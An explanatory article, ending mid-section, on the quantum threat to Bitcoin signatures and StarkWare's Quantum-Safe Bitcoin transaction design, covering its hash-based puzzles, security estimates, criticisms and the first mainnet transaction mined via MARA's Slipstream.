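# AI agents in StarkWare's competition to cut the cost of quantum-safe Bitcoin transactions

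## Why quantum computers threaten Bitcoin payments

Quantum-Safe Bitcoin (QSB) is a way to build a Bitcoin transaction, under the network's existing rules, that a quantum computer should not be able to forge. Preparing one is expensive because it takes a great deal of computing. In September 2026, StarkWare, Yukon Research and Eigen Labs opened a public competition to reduce that cost. After a week, StarkWare put the cost at about $67, down from about $320, and the news site Decrypt reported that AI agents were winning. Someone might pay $67 to send a payment this way because a quantum computer could forge the proof of ownership used in ordinary Bitcoin payments.

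### Keys, signatures and Shor's algorithm

Bitcoin's public ledger, the blockchain, lists amounts that somebody has received and not yet spent, instead of accounts. Each amount has a small program, called a locking script, that sets the conditions for spending it. To spend the coins, the owner has to satisfy the script, which nearly always means supplying a digital signature.

A bitcoin owner holds a private key, a secret 256-bit number from which wallet software computes a public key that anyone may see. The owner signs payments with the private key, and every other computer on the network can use the public key to check the signatures. Nothing else establishes ownership, so anyone who learns the private key can spend the coins, and no bank can reverse the payment.

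The two keys are linked by arithmetic on an elliptic curve. Bitcoin uses the curve secp256k1, whose equation is y² = x³ + 7 over a finite set of whole numbers. Points on the curve can be "added" to give other points on it, and everyone starts from the same fixed point G. If the private key is the number d, the public key is the point Q = dG, which is G added to itself d times. A computer can calculate Q from d in a few hundred steps by repeated doubling. Finding d from Q is called the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. The best publicly known method on ordinary computers needs about 2¹²⁸ steps, more than any conceivable collection of them could complete. Cryptographers call this 128 bits of security, where n bits means that an attack takes about 2ⁿ steps.

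In 1994, Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that can be used to recover a private key, d, from its public key, Q. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes its steps for Bitcoin's curve. The machine puts two registers, a and b, into a superposition of a vast number of values and computes the point aG − bQ for all of them together. Because Q = dG, that point equals (a − bd)G, so it stays the same when b increases by one and a increases by d. The results therefore repeat at a regular spacing that depends on d. Measuring the registers immediately would yield one useless random pair, so the machine first applies a quantum Fourier transform, an operation that brings out repetition. An ordinary computer then calculates d from the measurement, and signatures made with the recovered key are as valid as the owner's.

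### Which coins a quantum attacker could reach

Shor's algorithm needs a public key, which is not always visible on Bitcoin. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), from a group led by Google Quantum AI, gives the fullest account of who is exposed. It separates "at-rest" attacks, on keys that have been visible for a long time, from "on-spend" attacks, on keys that appear only while a payment is under way.

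Some Bitcoin locking scripts expose the public key as soon as coins arrive. The oldest writes the key directly onto the blockchain and still holds about 1.7 million bitcoin, including early mining rewards. Taproot, the newest standard script, does the same, which Babbush and colleagues call a security regression. It accounted for more than a fifth of all Bitcoin transactions in 2025. Most other scripts publish only a hash of the key, a short fingerprint from which nobody can compute the key. But spending from such an address permanently reveals the key, so any coins left there or sent there later are no longer protected. Exchanges and merchants routinely reuse addresses because a single stable address is convenient.

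Using blockchain data, Babbush and colleagues counted about 6.9 million bitcoin with visible keys, roughly a third of the supply. They treated as exposed every coin in the key-revealing scripts and every other coin whose address had already been spent from. This can overcount, because breaking a reused script won't always let a thief take the money. The method also misses keys that owners have disclosed elsewhere, such as to a portfolio-tracking service.

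Other estimates of the number of exposed coins are similar. Gershteyn and Alber (2026), in *Quantum Horizon*, compare 6.04 million from the analytics firm Glassnode with about 7 million from the news outlet CoinDesk. The investment firm Bernstein put the number at about 6 million as of May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bernstein Estimates 6 Million Bitcoin Could Face Future Quantum Risk* (2026). How many of the coins can still be moved to safety matters more than the exact total. Gershteyn and Alber estimate that owners could still move about 3.7 million to safer addresses. The remaining 2.3 million or so are dormant and many are probably lost, so nobody is likely to move them before an attacker does.

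Coins whose public key is hidden behind a hash become vulnerable when they are spent. The owner broadcasts a transaction containing the public key, and it waits in a public queue, the mempool, until a miner puts it into a block. Blocks arrive every ten minutes on average. An attacker who derived the private key during the wait could send a rival transaction with a higher fee and take the coins first. If the derivation took nine minutes, the attack could work only when the next block took longer than that, which happens about 41% of the time (e^−0.9). This figure assumes that the attacker sees the public key instantly and loses no time afterwards. Gershteyn and Alber estimate a realistic success rate closer to 30%. Address hygiene is therefore an incomplete defence, because every ordinary payment has to go through this wait.

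### How large a machine the attack needs

Estimates include two kinds of quantum bit, or qubit. Physical qubits are the actual devices, and they make errors constantly. Error correction combines many of them into one reliable logical qubit. The other main quantity is the number of Toffoli gates, which are basic logical operations that take up most of the running time.

In March 2026 Google's team estimated that breaking one Bitcoin key would take either 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. On superconducting hardware with one error per thousand operations, either version would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, nearly twenty times fewer than earlier estimates. A full run would last 18 to 23 minutes. Half of the work does not depend on the victim's key, so an attacker could do it in advance and need only about nine or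 twelve minutes once the key appears. Machines built from trapped ions or neutral atoms run a hundred to a thousand times slower, and Babbush and colleagues expect them to threaten only keys that have been public for longer.

The team withheld the circuits for fear of helping an attacker. It instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a circuit of the stated size exists and gave correct answers on 9,000 random tests. The proof covers one addition of elliptic-curve points, the step that accounts for most of the computation. The physical-qubit count and the nine-minute estimate depend on further assumptions about hardware that nobody has built.

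Outsiders soon caught up with Google. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), a paper from June, presents independent circuits with results similar to Google's. Eigen Labs turned Google's public checking software into an open contest, ECDSA.Fail, with more than 100 participants. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) defines a circuit's score as its qubits multiplied by its Toffoli gates. In about two months, participants cut the score for one point addition by 86%, to less than half of Google's figure, according to The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026). The comparison with Google is loose because the two projects count resources differently. The score also doesn't account for how many gates can run at the same time.

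Two estimates from the autumn cover the whole attack. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) estimate the resources it would need on the hardware of their employer, the French company Alice & Bob. A "cat" qubit suppresses one of the two main kinds of error by design, so it needs far less correction. They call their Bitcoin figures rough upper bounds, but the figures assume that the suppressed error never occurs during the computation, which goes well beyond what anyone has measured. Guang and colleagues start from a design with about 1,450 logical qubits and 40 million gates and split the attack into 102 shorter runs. Each run is easier to keep free of errors, but together they take nearly nine times as much work as three full runs of the original design.

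| Estimate | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026, fewer qubits | 1,200 | 90 million | under 500,000 | about 23 minutes |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026, fewer gates | 1,450 | 70 million | under 500,000 | about 18 minutes |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 1,462 | about 58 million | about 29,600 cat qubits | about 1 hour |
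| Guang and colleagues, November 2026, each of 102 runs | 1,246 | 11.9 million | no figure | no figure |

No quantum computer can do any of this yet. Gershteyn and Alber estimate that the best machines of mid-2026 have 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and at most about a hundred logical ones. In the largest public demonstration, in April, the researcher Giancarlo Lelli recovered a 15-bit key on a machine open to cloud users. He won a prize from Project Eleven (2026), a company that sells protection against quantum attacks. Bitcoin's keys have 256 bits. The same company cites an estimate by Caltech and the firm Oratomic that as few as 10,000 neutral-atom qubits could break one. That is only about ten times as many physical qubits as the best machines have now, but the machines would also have to run error correction at a scale nobody has shown.

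The date when a capable quantum computer will arrive is uncertain within wide limits. Gershteyn and Alber forecast about a one-in-six chance of one by 2035 and about a 60% chance by 2050. Their 2035 figure ranges from 8% to 24%, depending on how they weight expert surveys against hardware trends. Babbush and colleagues warn against waiting for demonstrations on steadily larger keys. They argue that once engineers solve the scaling problems, little time may pass between breaking a 32-bit key and breaking a 256-bit one.

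Bitcoin's signatures might also be at risk without a quantum computer. In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, meaning schemes designed to withstand quantum computers. Its statement, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), mentions undisclosed discoveries by AI companies that affect some cryptography now in use. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Bitcoin's curve is that size, but it belongs to neither of the two widely used families that Valsorda (2026) names in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. If he is right and the weakness extends to Bitcoin's curve, the signatures could fail. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident about what the statement implies, because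 the agency's older guidance already favoured the alternatives that Valsorda took as a clue. Experts who spoke to Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

### Why hash functions hold up better

A hash function turns any data into a short output of fixed length. Anyone can compute the output from the input, but an attacker who has only the output must try inputs until one produces it. For a 256-bit hash such as SHA-256, that takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Shor's algorithm relies on a repeating pattern that has no known counterpart in hashes.

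The best general quantum attack on hashes is Grover's algorithm, which finds one right answer among N candidates in roughly the square root of N steps. This halves the bits of security, from 256 to 128 for a 256-bit hash and from 160 to 80 for the hash in many Bitcoin addresses. Even 80 bits is harder to break than it sounds, because each step is an entire hash computation on error-corrected qubits, which is enormously slower than the same computation on an ordinary chip. Splitting the work among machines also helps little, since a hundred quantum computers finish only ten times sooner than one. For the same reasons, Babbush and colleagues dismiss the popular idea that quantum computers will take over Bitcoin mining, which is also a search for hashes.

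A payment that relied only on hashes would therefore keep a large security margin against quantum computers, while an elliptic-curve signature keeps almost none. Bitcoin scripts can already lock coins behind a hash puzzle, and people have used them for bounties since 2013. But a puzzle's solution, unlike a signature, isn't tied to a particular transaction, so anyone who sees it in the mempool can copy it into their own transaction and take the coins.

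### Why Bitcoin cannot simply switch signatures

A new kind of signature could address the quantum threat, and good candidates exist, but Bitcoin has no owner who could install one. Thousands of independently run computers, called nodes, each check every block against the consensus rules, which determine whether a transaction is valid. By default, nodes also apply stricter relay rules when deciding whether to pass an unconfirmed transaction to their neighbours. If a transaction satisfies the consensus rules but breaks the relay rules, nodes will accept it in a block but will not pass it on to miners, so the sender has to submit it directly to a miner. The first live QSB payment had to be sent this way, according to The Block's *First quantum-resistant Bitcoin transaction successfully executed, StarkWare says* (2026).

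Bitcoin's developers normally change the consensus rules through a soft fork, which tightens the rules so that old software still accepts new blocks. A hard fork can split the network in two, as happened in past disputes over how much data nodes should have to handle. Most post-quantum signatures are much larger than today's, so adopting them revives that dispute. Even a soft fork is slow. Taproot, for example, took three years and ten months from proposal to activation. After activation, wallets and exchanges have to update their software, and owners have to move their coins.

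*Quantum-Safe Bitcoin Transactions Without Softforks* (Levy, 2026) presented QSB in April as a way to make quantum-safe payments without waiting for a change to Bitcoin's rules. Each payment first requires a long trial-and-error search, which suits graphics processors (GPUs), chips that repeat simple operations in bulk. The search is measured in GPU-hours, each equal to one GPU running for an hour. Better software completes the same search in fewer GPU-hours, and writing it suits a coding agent, an AI model that writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little human help.

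### The organisers and their interests

StarkWare builds zero-knowledge proof systems for blockchains. Its proofs rely on hash functions, and StarkWare (2026) promotes its chief executive, Eli Ben-Sasson, as a pioneer of quantum-safe zero-knowledge proofs, so the company stands to gain when cryptocurrency holders take the quantum threat seriously. After the ECDSA.Fail results, Ben-Sasson told The Block that every published timeline for a quantum break "needs to be cut too". That claim goes further than the results, which provide no evidence about how fast the hardware will arrive. StarkWare (2026) also announced in February that one of its employees had co-written BIP 360, a soft fork proposal that offers a slower remedy.

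Eigen Labs develops EigenLayer, a system that lets holders of Ethereum's currency pledge it as security for other services. Ethereum accounts sign with the same curve as Bitcoin, so the company's own market has the same weakness. The Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) names Yukon Research as a partner in another open contest, where entrants bring their own AI agents. There is no public record of how Yukon makes money.

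StarkWare has the most to gain or lose from the outcome. Avihu Levy, who designed QSB, is its chief product officer, according to yyctrader in *StarkWare Researcher Publishes Quantum-Safe Bitcoin Transaction Scheme*. The company also helped run the competition and announced the fall in cost.

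## How the Quantum-Safe Bitcoin design works on paper

Levy's design, published on 9 April 2026, makes the secrets that the owner reveals depend on the exact transaction. This avoids the weakness of plain hash puzzles, whose solutions anyone can copy. Script, the language of Bitcoin's locking scripts, has no instruction that reads a payment's recipient or amount, so most of the design consists of indirect ways to get that information into a script.

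### Signing with a hash function

QSB uses a kind of signature that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport invented in the 1970s. To sign a single bit, the owner first picks two random secrets, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes the hash of each. The owner then signs by revealing the secret for the chosen bit, which anyone can hash and compare with the published value. A longer message needs one pair of secrets per bit. Each set of secrets can safely sign only one message, because a second signature would reveal more of them and a forger could combine secrets from both. The scheme doesn't use elliptic curves, so Shor's algorithm doesn't help an attacker forge signatures.

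Script can check a Lamport signature by hashing revealed values and comparing them with stored hashes, but it can't check one that covers a whole transaction. The usual 256-bit fingerprint of a transaction would need 512 published hashes. At 20 bytes each, they would take up 10,240 bytes, more than the 10,000 allowed in Bitcoin's old-style scripts. Hashing the 256 revealed secrets would also take at least 256 operations, more than the limit of 201. Even without these limits, Script has no instruction that produces the fingerprint. QSB therefore needs a much shorter digest of the transaction that Script can read and that an attacker can't reproduce with a different payment.

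A few weeks earlier, Robin Linus's *Binohash* had described how to make such a digest. Linus, who works at ZeroSync and Stanford University, wanted it for BitVM, a system that lets Bitcoin users check computations done outside the blockchain. Those users sometimes need proof that a particular transaction took place. Bitcoin Optech (2026), a technical newsletter, reported in March that Binohash gives scripts a limited view of the transaction without new consensus rules. QSB keeps Binohash's structure but replaces the part that a quantum computer would break.

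### The hash-to-signature puzzle

The replacement relies on a property of ordinary Bitcoin signatures. To sign, a wallet first hashes the transaction to get a number z, called the sighash. It then picks a random number k, calculates the curve point R = kG and takes that point's horizontal coordinate, r. With the private key d, it computes

s = k⁻¹(z + dr),

and the signature is the pair (r, s). The same equation can be rearranged to give the public key:

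Q = r⁻¹(sR − zG).

For almost any signature and any transaction, somebody can calculate a public key under which that signature is valid. Cryptographers call this key recovery.

In QSB, the locking script contains a fixed, public signature. The spender calculates and supplies the public key that makes this signature valid for the intended transaction. Bitcoin's normal signature check accepts the key only if it matches the transaction, so the script now holds a value that depends on the payment. Changing the recipient or the amount changes the transaction's hash, which changes the key. The signature doesn't prove ownership, because calculating the public key doesn't require a private key.

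The script next hashes the public key with RIPEMD-160, which outputs 20 bytes, and treats the output as a second signature. Bitcoin accepts signatures only in a rigid format called DER, and 20 random bytes almost never fit it. The spender has to keep changing the transaction until the output fits. The spender can then use key recovery again to find a public key that makes the second signature valid, and the script accepts it. A quantum computer that can calculate private keys still can't choose what RIPEMD-160 will output.

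In QSB, the software varies the transaction and checks whether a hash happens to look like a signature. Some press accounts describe this differently. The Quantum Insider's *StarkWare Researcher Demonstrates Quantum-Resistant Bitcoin Transaction* calls the method "signature grinding", in which the software repeatedly generates signatures instead of accepting the first valid one, but that is closer to how Binohash works.

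### What QSB changed in Binohash

Linus's own puzzle requires an unusually short signature. A signature gets shorter if r or s is a small number, and the smallest r for which anyone knows the matching k is 21 bytes long. Everyone has to use that r, so the only way to shorten the signature further is to search for a transaction that gives a small s. Linus sets the target five bytes below the normal length, and finding a transaction that meets it takes about 2⁴² attempts.

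A quantum attacker could avoid the search by using Shor's algorithm to find the k for a point with a much smaller r, even r = 1, which would save up to 20 bytes without further work. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Quantum Safe Bitcoin Scheme Achieves 118-Bit Security Against Shor’s Algorithm Threat* quotes Levy's remark that future scripts could adopt r = 1 as the new minimum once someone had found its k. Coins already locked under the old minimum would be vulnerable. Binohash was not originally meant to resist quantum computers, so this isn't a flaw for its original purpose.

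The other change concerns the last byte of a Bitcoin signature, which determines how much of the transaction the signature covers. One setting leaves out the outputs (the recipients and amounts), so an attacker who switched to it could redirect the money without invalidating the signature. Script can't easily inspect the byte when the spender supplies the signature, so Binohash requires four puzzle signatures, each with a different setting. QSB instead puts a fixed signature in the locking script, where the spender can't change it, and uses the setting that covers every input and output.

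### How many attempts a puzzle takes

Joseph Kearney writes in *Quantum-Safe Bitcoin Without a Soft Fork?* (QRL, 2026) that Levy's paper puts the chance that a hash has the right format at about 2⁻⁴⁶. Kearney is technical adviser to the Quantum Resistant Ledger (QRL), a rival blockchain.

The format Linus describes allows a rough check of this figure. A DER signature in Bitcoin has seven bytes of overhead, so a 20-byte string leaves 13 for r and s together. Each needs at least one byte, so there are 12 ways to divide them. For any given division, six of the overhead bytes must each have one exact value, which has a chance of 1 in 256⁶, or 2⁻⁴⁸. The seventh sets the signature's coverage, and the consensus rules allow it to have any value. Both r and s must also begin with a 0 bit, which happens a quarter of the time. The overall chance is therefore 12 × ¼ × 2⁻⁴⁸, or about 2⁻⁴⁶·⁴. This leaves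 out some finer conditions on r and s, but it is close to Levy's figure.

Each attempt has a 2⁻⁴⁶ chance of success, so a search takes 2⁴⁶ attempts on average, or about 70 trillion. About 39% of searches finish in less than half that many attempts, and about 14% need more than twice that many.

According to the broker TMGM's *StarkWare executive introduces Quantum-Safe Bitcoin to combat future computational threats*, Levy said that optimised code makes tens to hundreds of millions of attempts per second, depending on the hardware. In an early test, eight Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPUs completed the first of QSB's searches in about six hours, according to the news outlet Unchained. That is 48 GPU-hours, so if the run took an average number of attempts, each GPU made about 400 million per second, which fits the upper end of Levy's range. However, a single run could easily have been lucky or unlucky.

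QRL points out that nobody can make QSB's puzzle easier, because the signature format sets the odds. Changing the required length makes Linus's puzzle harder or easier. To make QSB cheaper without altering the design, programmers have to reduce the cost of each attempt. At April's cost per attempt, a transaction came to $75 to $200.

### The three searches

A single puzzle wouldn't protect a payment, because a thief can make 70 trillion attempts just as the owner can. QSB therefore has three puzzles, arranged so that the owner can solve them one at a time while a thief has to solve them all at once.

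Levy calls the first search pinning. The owner chooses the recipient and the amount, then varies minor parts of the transaction until the puzzle is solved. Binohash varies fields such as the version number and the lock time, which sets when the transaction may first enter a block. Pinning fixes the whole transaction, because any later change gives a new public key and a new hash that will almost certainly fail the puzzle. A thief who wants to redirect the payment must first repeat this search.

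The second search produces the first half of the digest. It uses FindAndDelete, an oddity of old Bitcoin software. When a script checks several signatures together, the software removes every copy of those signatures from the script before computing the sighash. Linus put a pool of dummy signatures into the locking script and let the spender choose which ones to check. Each choice removes different bytes, so each gives a different sighash for the same transaction. In QSB, a different sighash means a different public key and another attempt at the puzzle. The owner tries selections until one works. The positions of the selected dummies, such as the 4th, 19th and 73rd, are this half of the digest. Script can read them because the spender has to supply them.

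The third search repeats the second to find another selection, which completes the digest. The owner then signs both selections with the one-time scheme, revealing only the secrets for those positions, and assembles the transaction.

Suppose a thief copies the revealed secrets and changes the recipient. Repeating the pinning search costs the thief about as much as it cost the owner. But the secrets authorise only the owner's two selections, which will almost certainly not solve the altered transaction's remaining puzzles. The thief can afford to search for selections that do, but doesn't have the secrets for them. The thief therefore has to discard the transaction, pin another one and hope that the owner's selections solve its remaining puzzles.

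The owner's total work is therefore the sum of the separate searches, while the thief's chances of success in each are multiplied together. Three searches take the owner about 3 × 2⁴⁶ attempts, or 211 trillion. That is eight times as many as Binohash, which has six puzzles of 2⁴² attempts each. Tripling the six-hour test doesn't give a reliable estimate of the total time, because pinning and digest attempts change different parts of the data and may not take equally long.

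### Fitting the design into old-style Script

FindAndDelete exists only in Bitcoin's original script system. SegWit, a 2017 upgrade to Bitcoin, dropped it for new types of script, and Taproot doesn't have it either. QSB coins therefore need an old-style locking script, with its limits of 201 operations and 10,000 bytes. Instructions that only place data in the script's working memory don't count towards the 201, but every public key in a multi-signature check does. The common format that hides an old-style script behind a hash allows only 520 bytes, so the owner can't use it and has to include the full script when locking the coins.

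The byte limit affects the dummy signatures most. A normal signature takes up to about 73 bytes, so a pool of 120, the size in Linus's example, would fill 8,760 bytes, and two pools wouldn't fit. Linus reduced each dummy to nine bytes by using a bug. A signature can be set to cover only the output with the same number as its input. If that output doesn't exist, old Bitcoin software uses the number 1 as the sighash when it should report an error. A tiny signature made for that value is valid for any transaction that triggers the bug, and the script's author can calculate its public key in advance. Two pools of 120 then take 2,160 bytes, plus a little overhead. To trigger the bug, the input that spends the QSB coins must have no output with the same number. If the transaction has one output, for example, the QSB coins can't be its first input.

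The operation limit restricts how many dummies the owner can select. Choosing 8 from 120 gives about 840 billion combinations, which suits Linus's easier puzzle reasonably well. QSB's puzzle takes 70 trillion attempts on average, so those combinations would contain a solution for only about one in 84 transactions. QSB therefore needs either a larger pool, which takes more bytes, or larger selections, which take more operations. Quantum Zeitgeist mentions that Levy added "bonus keys" to make better use of the allowed operations.

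The limits also help explain why ordinary nodes won't relay these transactions. Default relay rules require a script to leave a single value in its working memory when it finishes. Linus's script leaves many, and clearing them would put it over the 201-operation limit. Using FindAndDelete breaks another relay rule.

### The claim of 118 bits

Levy claims about 118 bits of second pre-image resistance, meaning that a thief who has seen one transaction would need about 2¹¹⁸ attempts to find a different one that the same revealed secrets would authorise. Even at 10²¹ attempts per second, roughly the rate at which Bitcoin's miners compute hashes, that would take about ten million years.

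The design falls 20 bits short of the 138 that three 46-bit puzzles might suggest, probably because of concessions to Script's limits. For instance, if the bonus keys give the spender some choices that the one-time signature doesn't cover, a thief gets the same choices.

QRL also reports 78 bits of collision resistance, which measures how hard it is to find any two transactions with the same digest. The number is lower because the attacker may choose both transactions. Collision resistance matters for BitVM, where the spender may be the attacker, but much less for a simple payment, where the owner has already chosen one of the two transactions.

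Both figures are for an attacker who can run Shor's algorithm but has no quantum speed-up against hashes. Grover's algorithm would provide that speed-up, and published estimates of how much it would weaken QSB differ. QRL gives about 69 bits for second pre-images and 65 for collisions. Quantum Zeitgeist writes that the 118 bits fall by roughly half, which would leave about 59. QRL's 69 bits is half of 138, so it may come from counting the three puzzles at full strength.

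The ten-bit difference changes the thief's work by a factor of about a thousand, but the attack looks impractical either way. Each Grover step would have to include elliptic-curve arithmetic as well as several hashes. At a very generous rate of a million steps per second, 2⁶⁹ steps would take about 19 million years and 2⁵⁹ about 18,000. A million such machines would be only a thousand times faster, so the weaker case would still take about 18 years. The thief can't start searching for a match to the owner's selections until the owner publishes them, and has to finish before a block confirms the payment. Levy's paper likewise argues that Grover's algorithm is far less practical than Shor's. Levy's remark to The Quantum Insider that QSB "adds a second lock that a quantum computer has no shortcut for" is still too strong, because Grover's algorithm is a shortcut, even if it is probably useless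 here.

Kearney is less comfortable with 69 bits and compares it with the US standards agency NIST's lowest security category, which he describes as at least 128 bits against quantum attackers. NIST actually requires a scheme in that category to be as hard to break as the cipher AES-128, which Grover's algorithm reduces to about 64 bits by the same crude count. On that basis, QSB's 69 bits would be enough, but 59 would not. Against ordinary computers, QSB's 118 bits fall short of the cipher's 128. That is less than designers of new cryptography would normally accept, but still far out of reach of any foreseeable attack.

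### Objections to the design

Kearney's main objection is that QSB is "built on bugs". It depends on FindAndDelete and on the faulty sighash of 1, and later versions of Script removed both. If Bitcoin's developers removed them from the old version too, QSB would stop working, and its users might be unable to spend their coins.

*Binohash* relies on the same two oddities and offers some reassurance. Linus notes that a 2019 proposal by the developer Matt Corallo would have made FindAndDelete invalid, but that its current successor, BIP 54, leaves it unchanged. BIP 54 would limit each transaction to 2,500 old-style signature checks. A script that can run only 201 operations, with every multi-signature key counted, should stay well below that. Kearney also concedes that developers have good reason to keep the old behaviour, since removing it could freeze other people's coins. He expects any fix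 to come as a new version of the feature, and QSB would keep working if the old version remained available. The objection is right that QSB depends on the old behaviour, but nobody appears to be planning a change that would break the scheme. The objection matters more to someone who wants to leave coins in a QSB script for decades than to someone who plans to move them soon. Levy presents the scheme as a "last-resort measure", according to The Block's *StarkWare researcher proposes 'quantum-safe' Bitcoin transactions without a soft fork* (2026).

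A more basic uncertainty is whether the argument covers every possible attack. The 118-bit figure measures the work needed for the best attack that Levy considered, assuming that RIPEMD-160's outputs are as unpredictable as they seem. An easier attack could exploit some freedom that the analysis overlooked, and the coverage byte in Binohash shows how small such a freedom can be. The paper's argument can't rule out flaws in the script or the software, so an auditor would need to go through the actual locking script for other ways to satisfy it, then check that the software generates its secrets properly and never signs twice with the same set.

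StarkWare went further in its April notice, saying the work "proves" Bitcoin transactions can be quantum-resistant today. At that point the GPUs had completed only the pinning search. According to Unchained, Levy had not yet run the two digest searches from start to finish or sent a QSB transaction to the network.

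## The first live transaction, August 2026

In April, Levy had a design on paper and a GPU test of one of three searches. On 26 August 2026, the mining company MARA included a complete QSB transaction in block 964,199 on mainnet, Bitcoin's live network. The same day, StarkWare announced it as the first quantum-safe Bitcoin transaction.

### What the blockchain records

The Defiant's *StarkWare Says it Confirmed a Quantum Safe Bitcoin Transaction on Mainnet* gives the transaction's details from Blockstream's public record of the blockchain. The transaction had two inputs, of 39,179 and 10,000 satoshis (hundred-millionths of a bitcoin), and one output of 44,000. The remaining 5,179 satoshis went to the miner as a fee. The transaction took up 1,403 bytes.

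QSB protected only the 10,000-satoshi input. Those coins came from a funding transaction on 16 July, which was much larger, at 10,125 bytes. The full locking script probably accounts for nearly all of that and comes close to the 10,000-byte limit. The funding transaction's fee was 30,000 satoshis, three times the amount it protected. Gizmodo's *The First Quantum-Resistant Bitcoin Transaction Has Been Mined* uses a price of $80,000 per bitcoin for illustration, which would make the fee $24 and the protected amount $8.

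The transaction had only one output, so the QSB coins couldn't be its first input. Another input, apparently an ordinary SegWit payment, had to take that place. The transaction's virtual size, which counts SegWit signature data at a quarter of its real length, is 1,321 bytes, 82 bytes less than its actual size. That difference implies about 110 bytes of such data, roughly the size of one normal signature and its public key. QSB coins can't use SegWit, so the data must belong to the 39,179-satoshi input. If so, an elliptic-curve signature protected about 80% of the money in the first "quantum-safe" transaction.

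The risk extended beyond the 39,179 satoshis, because a Bitcoin transaction is invalid if any of its inputs has already been spent. A quantum attacker who saw this transaction before it was confirmed could have forged a rival payment from the ordinary input, which would have blocked the QSB payment too. The attacker wouldn't have gained the QSB coins, but their owner would have had to repeat the searches and reuse the one-time secrets, which weakens the scheme.

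The August transaction also moved the coins out of QSB. Another QSB locking script wouldn't fit into 1,403 bytes, so the 44,000 satoshis must have gone to another kind of address. The Quantum Insider's claim that the funds would remain safe if a powerful enough quantum computer appeared tomorrow is true only if the new address hides its public key, and only until somebody spends from it.

### Preparing the transaction

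Tomer Giladi, a StarkWare engineer, helped turn Levy's proposal into a working transaction, according to the cryptocurrency site COIN360. StarkWare said it used about 3,100 GPU-hours on roughly 100 GPUs, or about 31 hours if all of them ran throughout. It put the cost at about $320, or ten cents per GPU-hour. Earlier estimates for a QSB transaction had started at $75.

If the run took the average 211 trillion attempts, each GPU made about 19 million per second, compared with about 400 million in April's test of the pinning search. The two digest searches are probably the main reason for the gap, though luck and different hardware could explain part of it. QRL attributes most of QSB's cost to the digest searches, because every candidate requires a new sighash and another key recovery.

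The sighash takes a lot of computation in these searches because it covers the long locking script, and the software has to rehash much of that script for each new selection of dummy signatures. Pinning can reuse most of the earlier hashing by varying the lock time, which comes near the end of the hashed data. If pinning took around 48 GPU-hours again, it made up less than 2% of the total.

The Block reported that StarkWare's announcement described a search through "millions" of candidates, but the design's odds imply about 100 trillion. GPUs can divide the work with almost no coordination, so a thousand of them could have finished in about three hours for about the same rental cost.

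Anyone can check on the blockchain that the transaction contains solutions to the puzzles, and solutions this rare are good evidence of a very large search. But nobody can confirm the GPU-hours or the cost from the blockchain, because the transaction doesn't show how lucky the search was or what hardware ran it.

### The route through Slipstream

Bitcoin's default relay rules allow only a short list of standard script formats. This saves nodes from handling unusual scripts that may be slow to check and leaves unused features free for later upgrades. QSB's script isn't on the list. The July transaction created such a script, so it too would normally have had to be sent directly to a miner.

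The August transaction went through Slipstream, a service that MARA launched in February 2024 under its earlier name, Marathon Digital. MARA accepts a transaction if it meets the consensus rules and pays a minimum fee, according to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Miner Marathon to Start 'Slipstream' to Make Complex BTC Transactions Faster* (2024). Many miners join a pool whose operator chooses the transactions. MARA could offer Slipstream because it runs its own pool, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Marathon Launches Slipstream Tech Stack to Process Non-Standard Bitcoin Transactions*.

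Slipstream works as a private mempool. The sender gives the transaction to MARA, which holds it until its own pool finds a block. This can take much longer than the usual ten minutes between blocks. A pool with 5% of the network's computing power, for example, finds a block about every three hours and twenty minutes.

The public evidence fits this account. The Defiant reports that mempool.space, a website that tracks Bitcoin transactions, labels the payment "Non-Standard" and "Not seen in Mempool" and names MARA's pool as the miner. The second label reflects only what the site's own nodes observed, so it is weaker evidence than the contents of a block. MARA Foundation's *1st Quantum-Resistant Bitcoin Transaction Mined by MARA Slipstream* (2026) also confirms that MARA mined the transaction.

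QSB is supposed to protect a payment while it waits in public view, but this payment was sent privately to a miner, which limits what it demonstrated. An ordinary payment sent the same way would also keep its public key out of the public mempool, without any GPU search. QSB should add protection in three cases, none of which occurred in August: the miner is dishonest, someone leaks the transaction, or the network discards the block in favour of a competing one and the payment, now public, has to wait again.

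Users also depend on MARA's willingness to keep Slipstream open. MARA Foundation's *9k Bitcoin Rescued Out of Coldcard Multisigs* describes access as a public good "for the foreseeable future", but does not guarantee it. That article is about a different emergency, in which the custody firm Unchained used Slipstream to rescue clients' coins. Isabel Foxen Duke, who heads the foundation, said private mempools are not "an appropriate long-term solution" for quantum resistance, although MARA was happy to support "break-glass techniques" in the meantime. MARA earns fees from Slipstream, so her reservation is more informative than the company's praise for the transaction.

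In October, the veteran Bitcoin developer Peter Todd became Slipstream's lead maintainer. In an interview with the MARA Foundation, he described QSB as part of a longer history of private mempools helping developers try new ideas. The August payment fits this pattern, because developers could test the script on the live network without first persuading thousands of node operators to change their settings.

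### A valid transaction and a secure one

The August transaction showed that a complete QSB payment can satisfy Bitcoin's consensus rules, including the limits on old-style scripts. Bitcoin nodes ran the locking script when they checked block 964,199, and they accepted the result. Levy couldn't yet show this in April.

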